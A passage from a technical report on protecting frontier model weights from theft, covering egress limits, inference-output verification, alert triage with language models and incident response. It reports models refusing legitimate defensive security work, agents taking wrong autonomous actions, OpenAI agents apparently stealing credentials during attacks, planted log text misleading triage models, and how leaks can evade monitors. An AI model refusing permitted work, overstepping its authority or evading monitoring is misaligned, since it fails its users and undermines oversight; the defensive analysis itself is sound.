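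The same formula helps the defender when σ is small. Suppose an account normally sends 20 gigabytes a day out of the cluster, with a standard deviation of 10 gigabytes. If it sends an extra terabyte in one day, it exceeds its average by 100 standard deviations. If it spreads the terabyte over 100 days, each day is only one standard deviation above average, which is easy to miss. But the 100-day total is 1,000 gigabytes above average, and random variation in that total is only about 100 gigabytes, so the excess is about ten standard deviations. Defenders therefore do better by tracking narrow streams of traffic and keeping running totals than by watching a single graph of all traffic.

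The claimed theft at Tianjin was 10 petabytes over six months, an average of about 5 gigabits per second. Split evenly across 100 receiving servers, that would be about 50 megabits per second each, which a rule applied to each destination separately might well have missed.

All of the data would still have had to leave through the centre's own exits. On the example cluster, an extra 5 gigabits per second would raise traffic in any one hour by only 0.6 standard deviations, but the average over a week would be about eight standard deviations above its expected value. Real traffic is less regular because busy hours cluster together and usage grows, and the centre's normal volume is not public. Even so, a theft on that scale should have been detectable in weekly totals. Weekly totals would not reveal the theft of a 1-terabyte model, which is one ten-thousandth of the claimed volume.

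### Limits close to the weights

Defenders can instead put a boundary around the systems that hold the weights and let very little data cross it. Nevo and colleagues recommended a similar approach in their 2024 RAND report: keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces through which everyone else uses the model.

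A boundary should have few exits, because the limits on separate exits add up. A hundred gateways limited to 10 megabits per second each can together pass a gigabit per second. Each exit also needs an allowlist of destinations approved in advance. Each entry should name a particular storage account, not a whole cloud service. Otherwise, the allowlist would let through an intruder who uses well-known public services, as OpenAI's agents did.

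A volume budget limits how much data may leave over a longer period. If each account may send 50 gigabytes a month across the boundary, a thief with one stolen account needs 20 months to remove a terabyte, but a thief with 20 accounts needs only one. The defender therefore also needs a budget for the store that holds the weights. If that store may send out 200 gigabytes a month, the theft takes five months however many accounts the thief controls. Both budgets should count only data that crosses the boundary, because training jobs inside it read a whole checkpoint every time they restart. Enforcing the store's budget also requires tracing outgoing data back to the store, which becomes difficult once someone has copied a file to another machine.

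A rate limit is cruder, but it works even when the defender doesn't know which account is hostile. The defender can calculate it from the time needed to notice and stop a theft. If that takes 30 days and the smallest useful copy is half a terabyte, the limit is about 1.5 megabits per second. The response alone can take more than a week. In June 2026, OpenAI took the server offline eight days after an alert. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could have removed half a terabyte in under five days.

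A limit this low is hard to operate under. The security logs alone of a 10,000-node cluster, at the 650 gigabytes a day estimated earlier, average 60 megabits per second, so the log server would have to sit inside the boundary or have its own carefully checked exit. The limit should also be enforced by a switch or gateway that an intruder with root on a node cannot reconfigure.

Some legitimate transfers of weights have to exceed any such limit. For each one, two people should approve a release that specifies the model, destination, size and time. The gateway then opens for that transfer only.

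### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic has the best-known limit designed around the size of model weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold its weights. These were among more than 100 new security controls, many of which followed established practice elsewhere, and a longer report from Anthropic describes the bandwidth controls as more experimental than the rest.

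The company expected the limits to eventually become low enough that an intruder would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much else. More immediately, setting limits forced staff to find out how data was leaving their systems, which also helped detection and response. The report also describes a form of two-person control. An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.

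In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put egress limits first in a list of ten notable controls and said they make theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The list also includes a block on writing weights to cloud storage outside the security perimeter. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the ten controls were still in place, but the company had redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. None of these descriptions gives the actual egress limit, so an outsider cannot fill in Anthropic's row in the table of transfer times.

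Anthropic also does not intend these protections to stop the most capable attackers, namely sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new methods. In the August document, it acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop them.

An isolated network, with no ordinary connection to the outside, would restrict outbound transfers more than any rate limit. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and according to its safety roadmap it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon.

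### The inference exit

Inference servers hold the weights and have to send responses to users all day. Text is small, so operators can limit the outbound rate here too, but the limit has to leave room for the responses. A service that sends 1 terabyte of text a day averages 93 megabits per second. Even if the limit were set at that average, an intruder who controlled the servers and used all the allowed bandwidth could copy out a 1-terabyte model in about a day.

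Sending the weights openly in a model's answers would be easy to spot, because the answers would be gibberish. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied a more careful intruder, who hides pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers. Their defence works because the model's owner can largely predict its output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, a trusted copy of the model should pick the same tokens.

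In this system, the server that passes answers to users logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample and recalculates which token the model should have chosen at each position. This takes only one pass over the finished text, which is typically three to ten times as fast as generating it. The security team examines any large discrepancies.

Honest servers also produce some discrepancies. GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on, for example, how many requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change the choice between two tokens that were nearly tied. In the experiments, this left about 2% of tokens undetermined. The verifier therefore has to accept a set of plausible tokens, Aₜ, at each position t. By choosing among them, an intruder can convey at most

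log₂ |Aₜ|

bits. If only one token is acceptable, the intruder can convey nothing, and if two are, one bit. Adding this up over all positions gives an upper limit on the leak that holds however cleverly the intruder encodes the data.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the limit was below 0.5% of the information the traffic could otherwise carry. For a 1-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, that limit lengthens the theft from about one day to more than 200 days. But a service that sends ten times as much text gives the intruder ten times as many positions to use, and the intruder could then steal the same model in about 20 days.

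The false positive rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1%), but its list of contributions gives it as 10⁻²% (0.01%), a hundred times lower. On a billion tokens a day, the difference is between 10 million false flags and 100,000. The experiments also used only 500 prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens, on four models much smaller than the largest commercial ones.

Checking a sample is enough to catch a large leak. A terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages is 500 million messages. If 1% of them carry stolen data, a random check of 0.02% of all messages will include about 1,000 that do. The intruder must not be able to predict or influence the sample, or they will put the stolen data in messages that nobody checks. The method also works only if the logs and the verification server are secure and the intruder has no other way to send data out, such as varying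 the timing of replies.

### Combining weak signals across answers

Rinberg and colleagues left open how a security team should combine many slightly suspicious tokens into one decision. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, proposed keeping a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every answer. In simplified form, the score after J answers is

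M = (1 + λ(A₁ − q)) × (1 + λ(A₂ − q)) × … × (1 + λ(A_J − q)).

Here A is 1 if an answer contains a mismatch of a given severity and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much each answer counts. With q at 0.1 and λ at 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If one honest answer in ten has a mismatch, the average factor is exactly 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a leak causes mismatches in half the answers, the score typically passes 200 within about a dozen answers.

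The actual monitor averages seven such scores, for mismatches of different severity, and raises an alarm at 200. Honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that level. Adding another 1 in 200 for the chance of a bad estimate of q brings the total chance of any false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software stay like those used to estimate q.

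In tests on four models, the monitor caught every leak by an intruder who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. The 1,000 test sequences for each model were resampled from a limited set of recorded answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also turned Rinberg and colleagues' classification into an alarm that went off at the first "dangerous" token. It missed all of these leaks and went off on nearly every honest sequence. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this use, but the result shows why a security team cannot act on individual tokens alone.

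An intruder who also knows the seed is harder to catch. At the highest leak rate tested, the monitor caught this intruder every time on two models and almost never on the other two, where honest mismatches were more frequent. Some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 answers. The method is much better at protecting weights than at protecting passwords and keys. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, or a few dozen answers.

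Anthropic, whose employee Keri Warr co-wrote both papers, has since built a prototype that runs on its production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier plans, the project was meant to detect an attacker who had altered a model after training. The prototype is good evidence that such checks can run on a large commercial service, but Anthropic has not reported how much the prototype would limit a leak.

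### Smaller copies, patience, disks and deliveries

A thief can weaken all these limits by shrinking the files. Rinberg and colleagues treat weights as incompressible, but a thief may accept a less precise copy. Rounding from 8 bits to 4 would cut their 200-day transfer time to 100 days. Compression divides every transfer time by the same factor, so a defender can allow for it by basing limits on the smallest copy worth stealing. A limit based on the 14-terabyte checkpoint would be 28 times too high to stop a thief taking 4-bit weights.

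A patient thief is a harder problem, because one who stays below every limit will eventually get the whole model. Rinberg and colleagues accept this and argue that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be worth much by the time the thief has all of it. This is reasonable for a company that replaces its best model every few months, but less reassuring if the old model has dangerous abilities, because it will still have them after a better model comes out.

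Network limits don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. At a gigabyte per second, copying a terabyte to a portable drive takes 17 minutes. Defenders can block removable drives on machines that hold weights, encrypt the storage and account for every failed disk that leaves for repair or destruction. These measures may lag behind network controls. Anthropic's work on isolated environments did not focus on physical security to match, and the company added goals for data-center physical security only in October 2026, as it began to build more of its own sites.

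Legitimate deliveries make theft harder to detect, because weights have to reach the places where customers use them. In February 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service, so multi-terabyte models routinely travel to other companies' systems. A release record helps to distinguish these deliveries from a theft. If two people have approved sending 1 terabyte to each of four sites, 4 terabytes should leave, and a fifth terabyte needs an explanation. But the fast route used for deliveries is also the best one for a thief, so adding a destination to it should require the same two approvals as a release.

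The developer's own egress limits no longer protect a copy of the weights after it is delivered to a cloud provider. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that the weights can be no more secure than the cloud providers that hold them. It adds that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at those providers. A developer can partly address this by requiring equivalent controls from its partners, as Anthropic does, but it then depends on them to measure the data that leaves. In its August document, Anthropic expects the problem to grow as more computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security.

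## False alarms, analyst overload and automated triage

Harmless logins, jobs and transfers outnumber hostile ones so heavily that most alerts from even a very accurate detector are false alarms.

An alert is a true positive if the activity behind it was hostile and a false positive if it was harmless. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of hostile events that raise an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that are true positives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alert. People often mistake it for the share of alerts that are false, which can be many thousands of times higher.

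### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is when judging what a positive result means.

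Bayes' rule gives the exact figure. If I stands for a hostile event and A for an alert, the probability that an alert is real is

P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)].

P(I) is the share of events that are hostile, P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) is the false-positive rate. The result is the detector's precision.

Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 20 in every million records are hostile. If the detector catches every hostile record and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alerts are real. If it catches only 70% of the hostile records, that share falls to 58%. But with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts are real, even if the detector misses nothing. Axelsson concluded that false alarms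 limit intrusion detection more than missed attacks do.

The problem is harder in a large cluster. Suppose its detectors check 50 million events a day and an intrusion produces 20 of them.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Alerts that day | Real alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 518 | 18 | 3.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 520 | 20 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 68 | 18 | 26% |
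| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 60 | 10 | 17% |

Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would raise precision to 26%, while catching every hostile event would barely improve it. Checking 518 alerts at ten minutes each takes 86 hours, or a full day's work for about 11 analysts.

These figures are for the day of the intrusion. If the cluster has one such day a year, it gets about 182,500 alerts over the year, and only 0.01% of them are real. An analyst doesn't need to find all 18 real alerts, though. An analyst who opened 50 of that day's alerts at random would have an 84% chance of seeing at least one of them, but would still have to recognise it as real after months of only false alerts.

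### Overload and alert fatigue

Alert volume is too high when alerts arrive faster than the staff can read them. Alert fatigue occurs when people take alerts less seriously because so many earlier ones were harmless. A team with ten alerts a day has no volume problem, but it may still develop fatigue if all ten are false every day. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore every alarm if few were real, even with enough time to investigate them all. Hiring more analysts clears a backlog but does little to reduce fatigue, because the new analysts read the same false alerts.

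Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured alert volume at NCSA, the Illinois supercomputing centre, whose SOC has nine people. The centre's network monitor raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, with 24,000 to 134,000 a day. About 0.01% belonged to successful attacks. At least 27% were failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, which correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. For example, an administrator might cause one by copying a checkpoint to new storage.

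In Bayes' rule, benign triggers count as false positives because the activity was harmless. Many analysts don't call them that, so two SOCs with identical alerts may report very different false-positive rates. Despite their large volume, the network alerts at NCSA did not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks in the period, although the study did not include alerts from software on the machines themselves.

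In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives, and two disagreed. The interviewees attributed most of these to benign triggers. Checking them was tedious and could wear analysts down until they stopped reacting. The researchers recruited participants through senior managers, so the sample was not random.

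In a more recent field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC 30 minutes to judge six real cases from its records. The analysts classified cases correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the real cause. In one case, 11 of the 12 correctly dismissed alerts about software developers' traffic, but only one could explain why it was harmless. Participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the list of the company's machines.

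Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. On the two real attacks, the analysts gave 19 correct answers out of 24. Dismissing an alert because it feels normal is especially risky on a research cluster, where a job run by a thief may look normal too. None of these studies measured fatigue directly, as they could have by showing analysts similar alerts at the start and end of a shift.

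### Ways to reduce alerts, and their price

The most direct fix is to tune a rule by raising its threshold or adding conditions. A higher threshold for checkpoint reads produces fewer alerts but lets smaller thefts go undetected.

Suppressing alerts with known benign causes seems to take less work. In one of Moosmann and colleagues' cases, a scheduled security scan from a known server raised 15 alerts in four hours, and a single exemption would remove them. But the exemption would also cover an intruder who took over that server. An exemption should therefore specify the account, machine, activity and hours, and expire unless someone renews it. Even removing half of the false alerts in the cluster example would raise precision only from 3.5% to 6.7%.

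Correlation combines several alerts into one case. The simplest method groups alerts from the same machine or account. In November 2021 an intruder broke into a misconfigured database server at NCSA and used it to attack other machines. Yang and colleagues' timeline includes 1,100 alerts about that server, 1,069 of them for attempts to log in to web services. An analyst could handle all 1,100 as one case.

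A more ambitious method looks for combinations of signals that mean little separately. Suppose a cluster has 5,000 accounts. On a given day, 1% of them log in from a new address, 1% run a job that leaves its GPUs idle, and 1% send out an unusually large amount of data. If these signals are independent, the probability that a harmless account shows all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

which gives one false case about every 200 days.

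In practice, the signals often share a cause. A researcher visiting a partner laboratory may log in from there, convert a model's files without using GPUs and send them to a colleague. Suppose an account with a new address has a 20% chance of also running an idle job, and an account with both has a 20% chance of making a large transfer. The probability of all three is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0004, or two false alarms a day. Assuming independence would have understated the false alarms by a factor of 400, so defenders should use past records to measure how often the signals occur together.

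Correlation can also miss intruders who show only some of the signals. If a thief has an independent 80% chance of showing each of the three signals, a rule that requires all three catches 51% of thieves. A rule that requires at least two catches 90%, but raises about 1.5 false cases a day even if the signals are independent for harmless accounts.

Waiting for more signals also delays the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. When model weights are at risk, the wait may have to be very short, because an attacker with a fast link can copy them out within minutes. An unapproved transfer directly from the weight store, or any use of a decoy credential, should trigger an urgent alert without waiting for other signals.

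A risk score tracks an account over days or weeks. Each weak signal adds points, old points expire, and the SOC gets one alert when the total passes a threshold. This can catch a slow intruder whose signals never fall on the same day. But adding points assumes that the signals are roughly independent, and two rules that react to the same download will count it twice. Busy service accounts may stay close to the threshold, and an intruder who switches accounts starts again from zero.

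### How a language model triages an alert

A language model can investigate the alerts that remain. It typically receives the alert, including the time, machine, account and the rule that triggered it, and can search the SIEM for related records. It then dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst and gives a written reason. Some systems also use local knowledge, such as Elastic's triage agents, which read the rule's investigation guide and the reasons analysts gave for closing cases over the past 30 days. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system, AACT, which closes harmless alerts by imitating analysts' past decisions. Systems that learn from analysts may also repeat the analysts' mistakes.

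Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested whether a model can find the evidence it needs. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM and gave 1,247 alerts to GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Of these alerts, 225 were related to an attack. They tried five common ways of organising the model's reasoning. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

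The model often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong, when it may only have searched for the wrong thing. With one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when they found some. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

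Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among separate roles. A strategist gathers evidence and proposes a decision, an adversary challenges it without seeing the strategist's reasoning, and a judge decides or asks for more evidence. The judge may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search has been thorough. In one case, the strategist rated seven logins in three minutes as an attack with 95% confidence. The adversary objected that none of the logins had failed and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and the judge dismissed the alert.

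This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 1.2% of the harmless ones. It took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. If it did equally well on the cluster's 518 alerts, analysts would receive about 23, of which 17 would be real. The system would cost about 56 dollars a day.

The test is weak evidence that the system would do equally well. All but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. The other five involved scans for open services and a user gaining administrator rights, which are more typical of an intruder inside a cluster. The system missed four of those five. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario with more varied attacks, but both samples are small.

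The choice of model also matters. In the same system, Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, did as well as GPT-4.1 on 300 of the alerts, so a developer may be able to keep its security logs in-house. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, caught less than a tenth of the attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 135 triage cases and 25 longer investigations. Newer models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did much better than older ones, especially on complex tasks. In the triage cases, each alert came with the relevant network recording, so the models did not have to search for the evidence, the step where GPT-4.1 often failed.

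Human analysts make mistakes too. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced analysts detect 85–90% of genuine attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms.

### Measured time savings

*From Hype to ROI* (2026), which collects published measurements, cites a randomised trial in which analysts worked 22–26% faster with a language model, although experts were about 26% slower on one response task. It also cites operational records that link language model use to about 30% shorter incident resolution times, but this link is not proof that the models caused the improvement.

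The largest reported gains involve vendors' products. Bono (2025), who works at Microsoft, ran a randomised trial of the company's agent for sorting reported phishing emails. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many genuine attacks per minute, and their accuracy improved by 77%. They did not simply accept the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious. Sorting phishing emails is a narrower task than triaging alerts from a cluster, so the gain may not carry over.

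Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) found that analysts worked 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurately with a product from Dropzone AI. The study had 148 participants and tested only that product, though a press release on Business Wire called it independent. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the study used simulated alerts at the escalation stage. It therefore did not measure how well the product sorts the much larger number of false alerts that arrive before escalation.

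Analysts who can choose how to use a model seem to want it to assist them more than to make decisions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises a study of 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over ten months. The analysts mostly asked models to interpret raw records and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves.

### Hostile text and refusals

Intruders can write some of the text that triage models read. Cluster users choose their own job and file names, and outsiders control parts of web requests, so a log may contain instructions aimed at the model. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) planted such text in the evidence for simulated incidents and tested four models from late 2025. Obvious commands rarely worked, but text that fitted the incident misled the models in 15–25% of episodes.

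Barnes counted episodes in which a model acted on a name or address that appeared only in the planted text. The experiment does not show how often such text could make a model dismiss a real attack, which would help a thief more. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research review, found few tests of triage systems against attackers who adapt. Defenders can reduce the danger by requiring the model to check claims against records that an intruder can't edit. For example, if a log entry lists a transfer as approved, the model should look for the approval in the release records.

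A model may also refuse the work, as hosted models did with Hugging Face's attack logs. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from student defenders at an American cybersecurity competition. Three models from 2024 refused, deflected or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 18.9% for requests about incident response and 34.3% for those about malware. The models refused none about log analysis. They refused requests that mentioned authorisation more often than those that did not (21.8% compared with 11.6%).

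Newer models may behave differently, but the refusals at Hugging Face came in July 2026. An unattended triage system should escalate any alert that the model refuses to examine, because otherwise the alerts with the clearest signs of an attack may get the least attention.

### Letting a model act alone

Some SOCs already let models close alerts. Elastic does so for 12% of its cases. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees says a model there helps triage "impossible traveler" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The main argument for automatic closing is that the alternative is often no review at all. A team that can read only 100 of 518 alerts in effect dismisses the other 418 unread.

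The argument against closing alerts automatically is that nobody may look at them again. Missing an attack leaves the intruder free to continue, whereas a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. The risk depends on whether the model's mistakes are independent. If a model had an independent 40% chance of missing each of an intrusion's 18 alerts, it would miss all 18 less than once in ten million intrusions. But the alerts come from the same intruder, and a model that accepts a harmless explanation for one may accept it for all. Tsegai and colleagues' improved system missed all three alerts about service scanning, which may be an example of this.

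A defender can reduce this risk by still counting closed alerts toward the account's risk score and having analysts recheck a random sample of them every day. Any alert that involves access to frontier weights should go to a person.

Letting a model isolate machines or block accounts would save time when an intruder is moving quickly. The model could also act on alarms that people ignore. When thieves stole card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, a detection tool raised the alarm, but the security team did nothing. Staff had switched off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most SOCs avoid automated responses that could disrupt the business, because false alarms have made them distrust their tools.

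Barnes's experiment supports that caution. The models could isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts while a simulated attack continued. They identified the real threat whenever they acted, but 45% to 82.5% of episodes included at least one wrong action, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 acted in every episode, on average after about four of the 15 available steps. The models checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions. Barnes ran 40 episodes per model and did not test human analysts for comparison. Newer models may be more restrained.

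Wrongly pausing an outgoing transfer usually does much less harm than wrongly isolating a training node, because the sender can resume the transfer once an analyst has checked it. At these error rates, a model could reasonably be allowed to hold a suspicious transfer for a few minutes, but it should need a person's approval to remove a node from a training run.

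## Responding to a suspected theft of model weights

Once someone has put a suspicious transfer on hold, the security team has to decide whether it is dealing with an alert, an incident or a breach. An alert marks an event, such as a checkpoint read, that deserves attention. An incident involves at least an imminent threat of harm to information or systems, or of a policy violation. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the NIST guidance that defines events and incidents, leaves each organisation to define "data breach". For model weights, a workable definition is that someone without authority holds a usable copy outside the developer's control. If the team waits for proof of a breach before responding, the thief has time to finish the theft.

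Nelson and colleagues recommend declaring an incident when activity meets criteria written in advance, taking known false positives into account. For frontier weights the criteria can be short: any unapproved transfer out of the weight store or use of a decoy credential is immediately an incident. A full read of a checkpoint with no matching job, restart or approved task becomes one if nobody can explain it within 30 minutes, the limit OpenAI adopted for serious alerts after the July attacks. The explanation has to come from a source the intruder could not have falsified, such as a release record or a phone call to the account's owner.

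### What NIST's guidance leaves open

The 2025 guidance replaced a handbook from 2012, when responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new guidance drops most of the step-by-step instructions because the details vary too much between technologies and change too often. Instead, it lists results to aim for and leaves organisations to write their own playbooks.

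Much of the advice on incident response applies well to the theft of model weights. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading, and eradication means removing the intruder's access and fixing the flaws they used. Recovery applies poorly, because Nelson and colleagues describe it as returning systems to normal, for example from clean backups, and a theft of weights leaves the original file intact. Eradication doesn't affect the stolen copy, which may cause harm months later, long after every system is back to normal.

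A developer could respond to a suspected theft of model weights by opening one case for the intrusion and another for any stolen copy. The intrusion case closes when the cluster is clean, while the other stays open for as long as someone else could do damage with the model.

### An unexplained read on Sunday at 03:00

Suppose a company is training a model on 10,000 nodes. At 03:00 on a Sunday, a service account used for evaluating models starts reading the newest checkpoint from a node outside the training run. By 03:10 it has read all 14 terabytes, including the optimizer state, which an evaluation doesn't need. No restart is under way that would explain the read. An alert reaches the duty analyst at 03:12.

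All traffic leaving the zone that holds the weights shares a limit of 1 gigabit per second. A thief who began sending at 03:10 would finish copying half a terabyte of 4-bit weights by 04:17, or a terabyte of 8-bit weights by 05:23. If no one responded to the alert until 09:00 on Monday, nearly the whole checkpoint could have been copied.

The analyst first holds all outgoing transfers from that zone, and should not need anyone's permission to do so. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. Here, the analyst might be authorised to hold transfers, suspend an account and isolate a node that no training job is using. An incident lead could isolate any node. A named executive or their deputy would decide whether to halt the training run, but if neither answered within 15 minutes, the incident lead would decide. The executive needs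 a deputy because people are sometimes away, as the manager of Bath's cluster was in 2020.

The hold takes effect at 03:16. The gateway's records show that about 45 gigabytes have already gone to an outside storage account that the analyst doesn't recognise. That is less than 5% of the size of the 8-bit weights. The data could be a batch of evaluation results, the start of a theft, or the last part of one that began weeks ago.

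The analyst then phones the engineer responsible for the service account, using a number from a printed list. The company's chat system is a poor choice because an intruder may be reading it. OpenAI's agents, for example, took credentials for Hugging Face's messaging system. An intruder who can follow the discussion learns which routes out of the network are still open and when the responders plan to act. Responders need a channel set up beforehand, with separate accounts on devices that don't depend on the company's login system. They also need a way to check who is speaking, such as calling back on a known number.

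Automatic tickets can also reveal the response. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider creating them for certain alerts, but a ticket about a possible weight theft would warn an insider if every engineer could open it.

The engineer answers at 03:35 and knows of no evaluation that night, so the analyst declares an incident. If nobody had answered, the analyst would have declared one at 03:42 under the 30-minute limit.

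### Watching the intruder or shutting them out

Responders sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn what else the intruder controls. If they disable one stolen account too early, the intruder may switch to another that nobody has found, or erase logs before leaving. Nelson and colleagues mention redirecting an attacker to an isolated environment to gather evidence. They advise consulting the legal department first, and they warn that the attacker may gain further access during the delay.

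When responders suspect that someone is stealing model weights, they should block every route out of the cluster before they start observing the intruder. Observing a theft of customer records may be worthwhile if the records have already leaked once, but someone stealing weights gets closer to a complete model with every minute that a route stays open.

Responders can compromise by slowing the suspicious connection instead of cutting it. At 1 megabit per second, a day of observation lets out 11 gigabytes, or about 2% of the 4-bit weights, and the thief may mistake the slowdown for one of the cluster's many faults. This is reasonable only if the responders are confident that they know every way out of the cluster. In the Sunday case, they can't be, because they have known about the intruder for only half an hour. They can still observe a good deal after closing the exits they know about,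 including the intruder's attempts to find another.

### Isolating a node or halting the run

Responders can isolate the evaluation node without interrupting the training run, which doesn't use it. They should leave it switched on, since its memory may contain the intruder's programs and keys. But the cluster's recovery software may treat the isolated node as broken, reboot and wipe it, and restart the suspicious job on another node. Before isolating the node, responders need to exempt it from automatic repair and stop the service account from submitting jobs.

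Halting the training run is a much larger step. At $2 per GPU-hour, 80,000 GPUs cost $160,000 an hour. A three-hour halt, plus 15 minutes of lost work and 25 minutes to reload the checkpoint, would cost about $590,000.

Whether that is worth paying depends on more than the chance of a theft. If *p* is the probability that one is under way, *C* the cost of the action, *L* the loss if the theft succeeds, and *q* the amount by which the action lowers the thief's chance of success, then acting pays when

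p > C / (qL).

Suppose a successful theft would cost a billion dollars. While the routes out of the cluster are still open, halting the run might lower the thief's chance of success by 50 percentage points, which would justify halting if the probability that a theft is under way were above 0.12%. Once those routes are closed, halting might lower the chance of success by only one more point, and the threshold rises to 5.9%. Holding outgoing transfers for an hour might cost 5,000 dollars in delays and lower the chance of success by 90 points, so it is justified if the probability of a theft is above about 1 in 180,000.

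These inputs are guesses, but the conclusion holds across a wide range of values. An unexplained read of the weights justifies blocking outbound traffic immediately, but halting the training run requires further evidence, such as a sign that the intruder has administrator rights on the training nodes, which hold the current weights in memory. A company that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low, because most of the harm from a stolen model may fall on people outside the company.

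The formula leaves out one harm of acting wrongly. If the SOC stops work every weekend for no reason, engineers will ask for exemptions, and managers will grant them. This is a reason to keep each halt short and explain it afterwards, but a weak reason to wait, because a company can recover from an unnecessary halt but can't get back a stolen copy of its weights.

### Replacing credentials and keeping evidence

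By Sunday morning the company has an incident lead, legal advice and a senior manager on the call. The team now has to shut the intruder out of accounts it has not yet identified, and the order matters:

1. Create new administrator accounts for the responders, on clean machines, so that the intruder can neither watch them nor lock them out.
2. Suspend the evaluation account and end its open sessions. A new password alone may leave those running.
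3. Restrict access to the keys that decrypt the weights. If the thief has copied only encrypted files, this may still save the model.
4. Replace the keys that sign other credentials. While an intruder can forge credentials, as OpenAI's agents could in July, replacing them one at a time achieves little.
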